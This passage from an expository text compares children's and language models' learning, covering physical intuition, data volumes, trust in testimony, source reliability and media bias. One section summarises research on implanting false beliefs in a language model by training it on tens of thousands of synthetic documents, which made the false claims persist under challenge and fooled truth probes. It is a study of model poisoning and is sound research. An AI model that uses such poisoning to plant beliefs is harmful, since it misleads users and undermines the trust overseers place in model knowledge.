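Newer results make the contrast less sharp. Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models run their own tests on the blicket objects in a text game. The models were good at finding the rule when one object was enough, and worse when the rule required two. Adults have the same bias. In a 2014 study by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and others, young children learned the two-object rule more readily than adults did. None of these studies included the much stronger models of late 2026. A high score from those models would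 be hard to interpret, because their training text probably contains descriptions of the blicket experiments.

### A network trained on one child's recordings

Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues (2024) trained a network on data much closer to a child's experience. An Australian boy wore a head-mounted camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the video, about 1 per cent of his waking hours in that period, containing 600,000 still frames and 37,500 pieces of transcribed speech, mostly from his parents.

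One part of the network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words. Training made the two lists similar if the frame and the words came from the same moment, and different otherwise. To test the network, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the recordings. It picked the right frame 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When they shuffled the speech before training, so that the words no longer matched what was in view, the score fell to roughly chance. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 per cent on the same test.

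This is good evidence that a general learning method can connect some words to visible things from a small part of one child's experience. The connections didn't extend well to pictures of single objects on a white background, where accuracy was only 34.7 per cent. The network also received written words rather than sound, and it learned nothing about actions because it saw only still frames. The boy had also helped select what the network saw by turning his head towards whatever interested him.

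### Video networks and impossible events

Videos contain more information about physics than still images. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, studied V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. It predicts its own internal description of the missing part rather than the pixels. The researchers adapted a test psychologists use with infants, showing V-JEPA pairs of clips that match except that something impossible happens in one. They measured the difference between V-JEPA's prediction of what would come next and its description of what actually came next. If it has learned the relevant physics, this error should be larger for the impossible clip.

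V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98 per cent of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, where objects may vanish, change shape or jump. It scored 66 and 62 per cent on two other benchmarks. A smaller version did well on object permanence, the principle that hidden objects continue to exist, scoring 71 to 86 per cent depending on the benchmark. Its results on gravity were mixed, with 75 per cent on one benchmark and no clear advantage over untrained networks on another. It did no better than untrained networks on collisions. All the models' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the length of preceding video that worked best for each model and property.

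On IntPhys, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online, and both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen. Garrido and colleagues argue that networks don't need built-in knowledge of objects to acquire some intuitive physics. The result doesn't show that infants lack such knowledge, since they may have inherited through evolution what V-JEPA learned from video.

Programs that generate video start from random noise and remove it step by step until a clip appears. They are not trained to predict the future. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared such generators with V-JEPA 2, a later version of V-JEPA. They ran the generation process backwards from existing clips to recover the activations that would have produced them, then trained linear probes to classify each clip as possible or impossible. Averaged over two benchmarks,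 the best generator, WAN, reached 81.27 per cent, compared with 71.36 per cent for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators receive as input did no better than chance, so the generators must have computed the information themselves.

The ranking is less certain than this finding. The figures are averages over a network's layers, which lowers the score of a network that separates possible from impossible clips in only some of them. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that V-JEPA 2 is near chance on IntPhys for about the first third of its layers, then jumps to between 85 and 95 per cent. In *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking using other benchmarks and a more flexible probe. On the harder benchmark, the best V-JEPA model ranked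 every possible clip above every impossible one in 66.67 per cent of scenes, and the generator LTX-Video was more than 19 points behind. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores substantially, which suggests that the probes relied on motion as well as the objects' appearance.

Esmati and colleagues also disrupted one layer at a time with random noise while a generator made a video, and the resulting videos scored as less plausible on their probes. But the noise was random and the scores came from the same kind of probe, so this is much weaker evidence than the edits to Othello-GPT, which changed the network's moves to fit a specific new board.

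Video generators often break the laws of physics on screen, whatever they represent internally. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) tested Sora, Runway and other generators on scenes involving fluids, solids, light and magnetism, and found their physical understanding "severely limited". Newer generators exist, but the project page for *Predictive Structure Improves Video Diffusion Dynamics* still describes apples that float and objects that turn into something else when they pass behind a hand.

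Joseph and colleagues also tested whether video networks work like the simulator that Battaglia and colleagues proposed for people. A simulator would store a ball's direction of motion once, in a few numbers, and use it for every task. V-JEPA 2 spreads direction over dozens of dimensions, and these barely overlap with those that separate possible from impossible clips. The network represents motion, but apparently in a separate form for each task. Researchers still dispute whether people do the same.

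V-JEPA learns only from watching video, without acting. Garrido and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason it has trouble with collisions, along with short clips and too few collisions in its training videos. Adding actions can take little data. In 2025, Meta's researchers gave V-JEPA 2 less than 62 hours of robot video together with the robot's movements. It could then plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data.

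### How much data a child and a language model receive

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the estimate used for BabyLM, a competition to train language models on that amount of text. Fulman and colleagues report that Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens. That is roughly 1.5 trillion words, or 15,000 times the BabyLM figure.

Counting only words leaves out most of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. This comes to

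$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^7 \approx 10^{15}$$

bytes, around 50 times as many as in 10 trillion tokens of text at two bytes each. LeCun has elsewhere used a rate of 2 megabytes a second, which reduces the advantage to a factor of about five. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn, because each moment of vision nearly repeats the one before, while a sentence can report the result of a year's work.

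How V-JEPA's experience compares with an infant's depends on whether one counts repeated viewings of the same video. Garrido and colleagues trained one version on 128 hours of different videos, and it still picked the impossible clip more than 70 per cent of the time for every property they considered in IntPhys. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day sees that much in under two weeks. But the network processed the equivalent of 30 years of video during training, so it must have gone through those 128 hours about 2,000 times.

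## Studies of learning from other people and from the media

People were present at their own birth, but they know the date only because a parent told them or a clerk wrote it on a certificate. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) gives further examples of things children have to learn from testimony, such as the shape of the Earth, the existence of germs and the role of the brain in thinking. Most adults never check these either. A few have seen bacteria through a microscope, but they still rely on other people for the claim that bacteria cause disease.

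Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought no kind of reasoning was "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from what others report. A language model trained only on text learns everything it knows about the world from such reports, so it faces an extreme form of the old problem of whom to believe.

### When someone's word is enough

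Hume held that nothing about a report guarantees that it is true, so people are entitled to believe reports only because they have seen that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism. In its usual form, the justification for believing what one is told comes entirely from perception, memory and generalising from past cases (O'Brien, 2020, *Humeanism and the epistemology of testimony*). Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid argued that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that experience only teaches them when to doubt what they are told. If people needed evidence before they trusted others, small children would be the most sceptical and would grow more trusting with age, but Reid observed that children start out trusting and become more sceptical.

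In *Testimony* (1992), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody could meet Hume's requirement that trust in testimony rest on observing that it is usually accurate. Hume appeals to what "we" have observed. If this means the observations of humanity as a whole, each person knows of nearly all of them through testimony, so the argument is circular. If it means what one person has observed, that person has checked far too little. To confirm that birth certificates are generally accurate, someone would have to attend many births and then look up the certificates, and do something similar for maps, medical advice and history books.

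This argument is strongest against the demand that people justify their trust in testimony as a whole. A more modest reductionist asks only for reasons to believe a particular speaker on a particular occasion. A visitor may have good reasons to believe a hotel clerk about the way to the station, since the clerk works nearby and has no motive to lie. But the visitor learned much of this background from other people, so even on the modest view, people seem to have to trust others without such reasons at some earlier stage, probably in childhood.

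Coady may also demand more checking than Hume's argument needs, because a sample of checked reports can support a general conclusion. But the sample is lopsided, since people constantly check reports about the weather or what is in the fridge and hardly ever check reports about germs or the Middle Ages. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether someone who is right about things we can check is also likely to be right about things we can't.

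The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists whether a source must know what it passes on as one of its central questions. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but thinks it her duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. She tells her class that modern humans descend from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. Lackey argues that the pupils now know this but the teacher doesn't, because knowing something requires believing it. On her account, whether listeners gain knowledge depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, not on what the speaker believes.

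One objection is that the biologists who worked out human ancestry do know it, so the teacher only passes on their knowledge. That may be right, but the person the pupils learn from still need not know it. Another objection is that the pupils were lucky, since the teacher might have taught them her own opinion. Lackey designed the example to avoid this by giving the teacher a firm sense of duty, so she would not easily have said anything else.

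If Lackey is right, people can learn from a language model even if it knows and believes nothing, provided that its statements are reliable. Lackey's teacher makes reliable statements because she follows a curriculum that experts wrote and others can correct. Next-token prediction has no such safeguard. It fits a network to false texts as readily as to true ones, so in this respect the network is even less selective than Reid's child. The network might still learn to treat sources differently if only some texts help to predict the rest.

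### Whom young children believe

Since the early 2000s, Paul Harris, Melissa Koenig and their colleagues have tested whether young children keep track of who has been right. In a typical experiment, children watch a film in which two adults name familiar objects. One names them correctly, and the other names them incorrectly, for example by calling a spoon a duck. The adults then give different names to an object the children have never seen, such as a part of a garden sprinkler, and the children choose which name to accept. In an experiment by Koenig and Harris (2005), 4-year-olds preferred the accurate adult, while 3-year-olds showed no preference.

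Later experiments also found some of this ability in 3-year-olds. Pasquini and colleagues varied how often each adult was right. The 4-year-olds followed the more accurate adult even when one was right 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. The 3-year-olds did so only when one adult made no mistakes. In a separate experiment, Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that children of both ages still preferred the accurate adult up to a week later.

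Children outside the laboratory usually learn from people they know. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, therefore tested 61 children aged 3 to 5 with a teacher from each child's own preschool and a teacher from another. At first, children of all three ages preferred to ask the familiar teacher and to accept the names she gave. They then watched one of the two teachers name four ordinary objects wrongly, for example by calling a brush a plate. This hardly affected the 3-year-olds, who still preferred their own teacher even if she had made the mistakes. The 4-year-olds trusted their own teacher more if she had been accurate and lost their preference for her if she had not. The effect was stronger in the 5-year-olds.

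Similarly, a speaker's confidence sways children less when the speaker has been wrong before. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* reports that preschoolers sided with a confident speaker over a hesitant one in 59 per cent of trials, but in about 40 per cent when the confident speaker had earlier been wrong about some familiar animals.

Young children find agreement harder to discount. Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009), in *Going With the Flow*, showed 3- and 4-year-olds three unfamiliar objects and asked four adults to point to the "modi". Three pointed to one object and the fourth to another. The 3-year-olds chose the majority's object in 67 per cent of trials and the 4-year-olds in 70 per cent, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. Two members of the majority then left, and the children still tended to trust the remaining one over the dissenter when the two disagreed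 about new objects. In a second experiment, two adults each pointed to the same object with one hand, while the dissenter pointed to another with both hands. The children still followed the majority, so they were not simply choosing the object that the most hands pointed to.

Bernard, Proust and Clement (2015), in *Four- to Six-Year-Old Children’s Sensitivity to Reliability Versus Consensus*, tested whether children favor a group that agrees or a dissenter who has been reliable. Children aged 4 and 5 were more likely to accept names from the group, even though it had proved unreliable, whereas 6-year-olds were more likely to accept the dissenter's.

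Three people who agree are better evidence than one only if they didn't all get the answer from the same source. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* (2025) points out that young children may be judging the informants and not the quality of their information, and that it is unclear whether children notice when informants depend on one another. In 2019 Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found that adults were about as convinced by several articles that all relied on one source as by articles that relied on several sources.

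These experiments support both Hume and Reid. The 3-year-olds who stood by their own teacher trusted her almost regardless of what she said, as Reid would expect, and the older children judged her by her record, as Hume recommends. The effects are often modest, though. After the rest of the majority had left, the children accepted the remaining member's word in only about 60 per cent of trials. The children also had to choose between two people who disagreed, so the experiments show whom they preferred, but not that they would reject the less accurate person's word if nobody else had spoken.

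### Networks that learn which sources to use

The text used to train a network may contain marks of its source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether such marks can affect what a network learns. They gave famous people invented names and trained a language model with 2.8 billion weights on lines such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the invented name and "qwerty" is a random string that stands for a source. Other training lines contained questions about xyz, with answers that were true of Cleopatra. A different random string stood for an unreliable source. When a line with that string paired "abc" with Socrates, the answers about abc were never true of Socrates.

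The researchers then trained the model on new names from both sources, this time without any questions. All the new lines were correct, but the model answered questions better about people whom the reliable source had named. A model that ignored the strings would have answered equally well about both groups. The researchers' model had learned to predict the lines from both sources equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions.

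The gap was small but appeared consistently over 20 repetitions, and it was wider in larger models. When each source kept to its usual behaviour only 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on the reliable source's occasional falsehoods than on the unreliable source's occasional truths. On one test, the model did even better with names from a source it had never encountered, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain. It may have relied on every source at first and learned mainly to discount the unreliable one.

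Labels that show where a text came from can also affect how much a network stores. In one part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on data that was seven eighths junk, and found that the networks stored far less of the useful data unless they were trained much longer. They then put a special token at the start of every useful text, similar to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia article. With this token, a network that had seen each useful fact 300 times stored about as much as a network trained without junk had stored after 100. The network had learned, without being told, that the token marked texts worth remembering. But the junk was random, not false, so the experiment didn't test whether a network can learn which sources to believe.

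Researchers have since tried this with real web addresses. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting each page's address before its text made training up to 33 per cent faster. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them, while labels for topic and educational quality made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores can help too.

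None of these results shows that the networks learned which websites to trust. An address also reveals a page's subject, style and likely readers, which help to predict its words. If credibility were the main benefit, even a coarse quality label should have helped a little. Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at working out the kind of text from a short prompt, apparently because they had come to depend on the label.

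In all these experiments, the speaker is only a string of characters. A preschooler knows a teacher by her face and voice, has months of experience with her, and can ask her what she meant. Harris, Koenig and colleagues report in *Cognitive foundations of learning from testimony* that even infants seek information from people who seem well informed, whereas a network in training can't choose whom to ask. The children could also see the objects for themselves, and every 3- and 4-year-old in the first teacher experiment went on calling a spoon a spoon, whichever teacher had misnamed it. A network trained on text can detect that two sources disagree, but it has only more text to use in determining which one is right.

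### Training a model on false documents

If a network can check claims only against text, enough false text should be able to mislead it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how thoroughly false text can do this in *Believe It or Not*. They had a language model write 40,000 documents for each of 24 false claims, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that treated the claim as true. They then trained a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350.

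The trained model repeated the claim and also used the higher temperature when it wrote a program for a smart oven and when it estimated how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. When Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, few answers changed. In debates with a second model that pointed out contradictions, the trained models usually kept to the false claims and often argued back. Linear probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones mostly classified the false claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

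Claims that contradict basic science were less firmly established. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this rule to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. For more plausible claims, such as a false account of a golfer's career decision in 2022, often none of the linear probes the researchers trained could distinguish the claim from genuine knowledge.

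The apparent credibility of the documents made no difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to quote real, respected institutions, invented ones, or none, and the models accepted the claims to the same degree. It mattered much more that the documents stated the claim directly and were consistent with one another. Models trained on many kinds of document also applied the claim more widely than models trained on paraphrases of a single text.

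This seems to contradict the finding that models absorb more from reliable sources. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained their model on many cases in which one source was right and the other wrong. Slocum and colleagues changed the names in their documents without training the model on a comparable record for those names. Their documents also never disagreed, and 40,000 of them may have been enough to make the model treat their claims as true regardless of who seemed to have written them. A fairer test of credibility would use fewer documents and include respected and obscure sources that contradict each other.

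It would also be unfair to call the models unusually gullible. The documents for one claim came to about 20 million tokens, or roughly 15 million words, which would take a person about 1,000 hours to read. Few people could read that much text supporting the same claim and still doubt it. The effect usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which is still 50 to 250 hours of reading. People can also be swayed by far less. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found in 1977 that students rated statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them before, and many later experiments have found the same.

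Telling a model something in the prompt has a much weaker effect than training. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the instructions, the model used it in its answers but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to make models keep such claims by first training a model on documents that agreed with whatever list of facts came before them. That model was less likely than an ordinary one to give up claims in its prompt, but in longer arguments it still gave them up more easily than a model gave up claims it had learned from 10,000 documents.

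### Weighing a source in the prompt

Chatbots often search the web and read pages that contradict what they learned in training. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 models respond to such conflicts. They asked each model for a number, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. They then told it that a named news site gave a different figure and asked again. The 132 sites varied in popularity and in how reliable professional raters considered them.

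The models changed their answers by almost the same amount whether or not the site was reliable. Popularity affected them about twice as much as reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at accepting corrections that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at weighing the source. Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the site's reliability before answering, helped somewhat.

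Ashkinaze and colleagues also surveyed 299 American users, most of whom agreed that a model should give more weight to reliable sources. They didn't test whether the users would do so themselves. Many people would not recognise most of the 132 sites, and a site's general reputation may be a poor guide to whether its figure for Angolan schools is right. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

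Some models are swayed even by advice they have been told is worthless. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, exam questions with four possible answers, and told them which answer a predictor had chosen and how often that predictor was right. A predictor that is right 25 per cent of the time gives no information, and the choice of one that is right 0 per cent of the time should be ruled out. Both models moved towards the predictor's choice in both cases, and they moved further for a predictor that was right 1 per cent of the time than for one that was right 5 per cent of the time.

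People's estimates can also be influenced by irrelevant numbers. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw the number 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel.

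*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) came closest to repeating, with language models, the experiments done with children. Six models read a log of two villagers' weekly forecasts of a river's level in an invented village. One villager had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. The models then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely various claims were to be true when one villager or the other made them.

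For new forecasts about the river, all six models gave the better forecaster more credence, by 15.5 to 41.1 points. Five of them also gave that forecaster more credence on hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever, by 18.2 to 30.3 points. For spiritual causes, such as whether the spirits of a burial ground had caused the fever, the largest difference was only 5.8 points. When the better forecaster credited the forecasts to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, the models gave the forecaster's record less weight, even on natural causes.

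This bears on Hume's problem of moving from what one can check to what one can't. Most of the models treated successful forecasts as evidence about goats and fevers but not about ghosts, which is sensible if measuring a river teaches someone nothing about ghosts. The models' disbelief in spirits explains part of the pattern, because claims they already rated near zero had little room to move. Guan therefore also asked the models to answer as lifelong residents of a village where everyone accepts that spirits exist. Four of the five models still gave the forecasting record more weight on natural causes than on spirits, but the fifth no longer did.

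Nobody tested people on the village task, but Guan compared models with people on a different task that used obscure New Age statements. People in 24 countries found the statements more credible when they were attributed to a scientist (4.34 on a seven-point scale) than to a spiritual leader (3.69). Most of the models found them more credible from the spiritual leader. Because the statements were meaningless, neither preference is obviously better.

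Guan's results look much better for the models than those of Ashkinaze and colleagues, probably because Guan put the whole record in the prompt. A model can count 18 correct forecasts in its prompt, but to judge a news site it has to combine what it learned about the site from texts scattered through its training data. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which found every model it tested far from perfect at judging sources, points out that models rarely see several documents on the same subject together during training. Children, by contrast, often hear two people disagree in the same conversation, and sometimes see who turns out to be right.

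### Newspapers, television and fear

Most adults hear about murders, plane crashes and tornadoes from journalists. Editors choose stories partly because the events are unusual, so a reader who took the news as a representative sample would misjudge how common different causes of death are.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to judge how often Americans died from 41 causes, from smallpox vaccination to heart disease. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also appeared to overestimate dramatic causes such as homicide and underestimate less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Many thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. Warning people about these biases and asking them to avoid them did not help. But when asked which of two causes was more common,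 people were usually right if one killed more than twice as many people as the other. They knew roughly how the causes ranked even though they misjudged the numbers, much as the language models placed cities in the right country but got their locations wrong.

Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) then counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the newspapers carried about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. The two newspapers had very similar biases, and people tended to give higher estimates of deaths from causes that received more coverage. This seemed to explain the errors in their estimates, and it became a standard example of how the media distort beliefs.

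The example has not held up well. Thorsten Pachur, a psychologist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), reanalysed the original data together with later repetitions of the study. According to a TUM statement (2024), the belief that media coverage makes people misjudge dramatic causes of death rested essentially on that one study from 1978. Pachur confirmed that newspapers report dramatic deaths far too often. But only the original data showed people reliably overestimating these deaths, and the studies taken together suggested no such bias. People's estimates matched the deaths they knew of among family, friends and acquaintances better than they matched newspaper coverage. If Pachur is right, people have a second source of evidence besides the news and make good use of it.

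A similar dispute concerns television. From the late 1960s, the communications researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues counted acts of violence in American television programmes and found that characters experienced violence far more often than real people did. They then found that heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to overestimate their chances of becoming a victim and to agree that most people are just looking out for themselves. Gerbner concluded that television teaches heavy viewers to see a "mean world".

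However, heavy viewers also tend to be older, poorer and less educated than light viewers, and some live in places where fear of crime is reasonable. In 1979 Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed people in parts of Toronto with high and low crime rates. Heavy viewers were more afraid overall, but most of the relationship disappeared once the researchers allowed for where people lived. In 1980 Paul Hirsch and Michael Hughes separately reanalysed the national survey data that Gerbner's group had used. Very little of the effect was left when they controlled for several characteristics at once, such as age, sex, race and education.

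Gerbner and his colleagues replied that television affects some groups more than others, and that averages can hide this. Television might bring people with different backgrounds closer to a common outlook, or it might reinforce the fears of those who already live with crime. But between them, these two ideas could fit almost any pattern of results. In 1997 Michael Morgan and James Shanahan, who support Gerbner's theory, combined two decades of studies and found an average correlation of about 0.09 between viewing and people's answers. Viewing would then account for less than 1 per cent of the variation in those answers. Even that may overstate television's influence, since frightened people may stay at home and watch more of it.

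The studies of deaths and of television therefore give only weak support to the idea that people absorb the media's picture of the world wholesale. The studies are less informative about places and events that people have not experienced. Someone in Toronto can compare a television crime series with their own street, but has no experience to compare with a report from a distant war.

### Facts that nobody bothers to write down

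Almost all writing leaves out things that readers already know, and newspapers leave out more than most. People who try to be informative, as the proof about entailment by Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen assumes they do, don't state what their readers know. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called the result reporting bias in 2013. In a large collection of text, they found the word "murdered" several times as often as "breathed", so estimating how common events are by counting words would make murder seem more common than breathing.

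*The World of an Octopus* (2021) measured this bias for colour. Writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, because nearly all bananas are, but they often give the colour of a shirt or a car. They were less likely to state the colour of objects that have one typical colour than of objects that come in several. The colours they did state for objects with one typical colour also matched people's judgements less well. Language models trained on the text inherited the problem and were worst at the colours of these objects.

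Larger models largely overcame reporting bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models including GPT-3 and PaLM for the typical colours of objects. These models were far more accurate than earlier, smaller ones and closer to human judgements. Some writers mention that bananas are yellow, in children's books for instance, and a large enough model can apparently learn more from these few statements than from the many mentions of green or brown ones. The same should be true of causes of death. Newspapers overreport murder, but a network that has learned from mortality tables, which are also text, doesn't need to estimate death rates from news coverage.

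More text teaches a model ordinary facts only if somebody has written them down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) studied models that learn from captioned pictures. People who post a photograph of a football match are unlikely to mention how many players it shows or who is standing behind whom, so the captions give a model little practice in counting or judging position. The study found that larger models and more captions of the same kind did not solve this, although the trend might change at much larger scales. Asking caption writers to include such details showed more promise. A child can get the same information by looking, or by asking somebody to count the players.

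## Comparisons of blind people, sighted people and language models

People born blind can't see that a banana is yellow, and they can't feel or hear its colour. They must learn about colour from other people's words or their own reasoning. Researchers therefore treat blindness as a natural experiment (a comparison they didn't have to arrange) on how much a person can learn about the visible world without seeing it. A language model trained only on text is in a similar position, though it has no senses at all and is trained on far more text than any person has read.

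According to *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), the philosopher John Locke argued that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand light and colour. A blind person who had heard that marigolds are yellow could repeat the fact, but might think that "yellow" described how a marigold feels. But Locke thought a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, because touch has taught them about shapes.

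In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red and orange are similar, and that both differ from blue and green. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, cites studies showing that language models trained only on text can reproduce these similarities. Language also seems to pass on odder associations. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, by Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

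One earlier result is closer to what Locke expected. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that many blind people can say what colour common fruits and vegetables are, but don't use colour when asked to sort them into groups. Similarly, some language models could represent a grid of words but couldn't answer questions about it.

### Sorting animals by shape, texture and colour

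Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. The participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order of similarity, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.

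They also measured how easily sighted people could put each property into words, using the labels these participants gave their piles. The measure is the chance that two words picked at random from the labels for an animal are the same:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)},$$

where $N$ is the total number of words and $n_i$ is the number of times people used word $i$. If eight people say "grey" and two say "brown", for example, $D$ is $(56 + 2)/90$, or about 0.64.

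| Property | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group | Ease of naming ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on animals' colour and agreed very little with one another about it, with an average correlation of 0.18 between one blind person and the blind group. If they had learned about animals mainly by remembering sighted people's descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people can describe it in a word or two.

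Blind participants' answers suggest that they were inferring an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was. When Kim and colleagues asked whether various animals have skin, scales, feathers or fur, 30 per cent of blind participants chose fur for elephants, 45 per cent for rhinos and 50 per cent for hippos, while nearly all sighted participants chose skin. Most land mammals are furry, so fur was a sensible guess. For sharks, 55 per cent of blind participants chose scales, compared with 20 per cent of sighted ones. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. Participants were also asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape. Most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

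This kind of reasoning is little help with colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. It also explains why blind participants did better with broad groups than with the animals within them. Like the people in San Diego who misplaced Reno, they filled gaps with sound general knowledge and got some details wrong.

Kim and colleagues admit that they can't fully rule out Locke's explanation, that a blind person has no memory of white to connect with the word. Sighted people may also talk about animals' colours less often than they could. Animals may be an unusually hard case because people in industrial societies have little to do with most of them. Blind adults seem to agree more with sighted people about the colours of common fruits and vegetables than about the colours of animals.

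### Whether word statistics could explain the answers

*Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, a letter to the same journal by Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, argued that Kim and colleagues had been too quick to dismiss language itself as the source. Lewis and colleagues measured the distances between static word embeddings for different animals. These distances correlated with how both blind and sighted people had sorted the animals. The embeddings contained a rough version of the animals' family tree, but much less information about colour than about shape. In an earlier study, blind and sighted people's judgements of the meanings of words such as "twinkle" and "sparkle" had a correlation of 0.90 with each other. The embeddings had a correlation of 0.63 with the blind group's judgements and 0.59 with the sighted group's.

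So text contains a lot of information about appearance, and a program with no separate means of reasoning can extract some of it. But this doesn't show that blind people learn the same way. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Lewis et al.*, pointed out that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the embeddings on every property. The embeddings also implied that goldfish have feathers, a mistake people never make.

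A second letter, by Markus Ostarek and colleagues, suggested that blind people do memorise what they hear about colours, but that what they hear is misleading. In film and television subtitles, "elephant" occurs more often with "white", "pink" and "blue" than with "grey". In *Reply to Ostarek et al* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny argued that blind participants were still more likely to name an animal's usual colour than an unusual one, so they can't simply have been relying on how often words occur together. People who hear of the Red Lion Hotel don't conclude that lions are red, and they can infer from "this crow is white" that most crows aren't.

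The two sides are closer than they seem in this exchange. Kim and colleagues accept that blind people may well learn from language which animals are birds, and Lewis and colleagues accept that everyone uses inference. The mistakes about goldfish and elephants are evidence against simple counting and the embeddings of 2019, but not against every way of learning from patterns in text, because later large language models avoided most of the similar errors about the colour of bananas. Some evidence also suggests that blind people are more sensitive to such patterns than sighted people. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* reports that blind participants were faster than sighted ones at recognising words with many close neighbours in meaning, as measured from text.

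### Reasons for an object's colour

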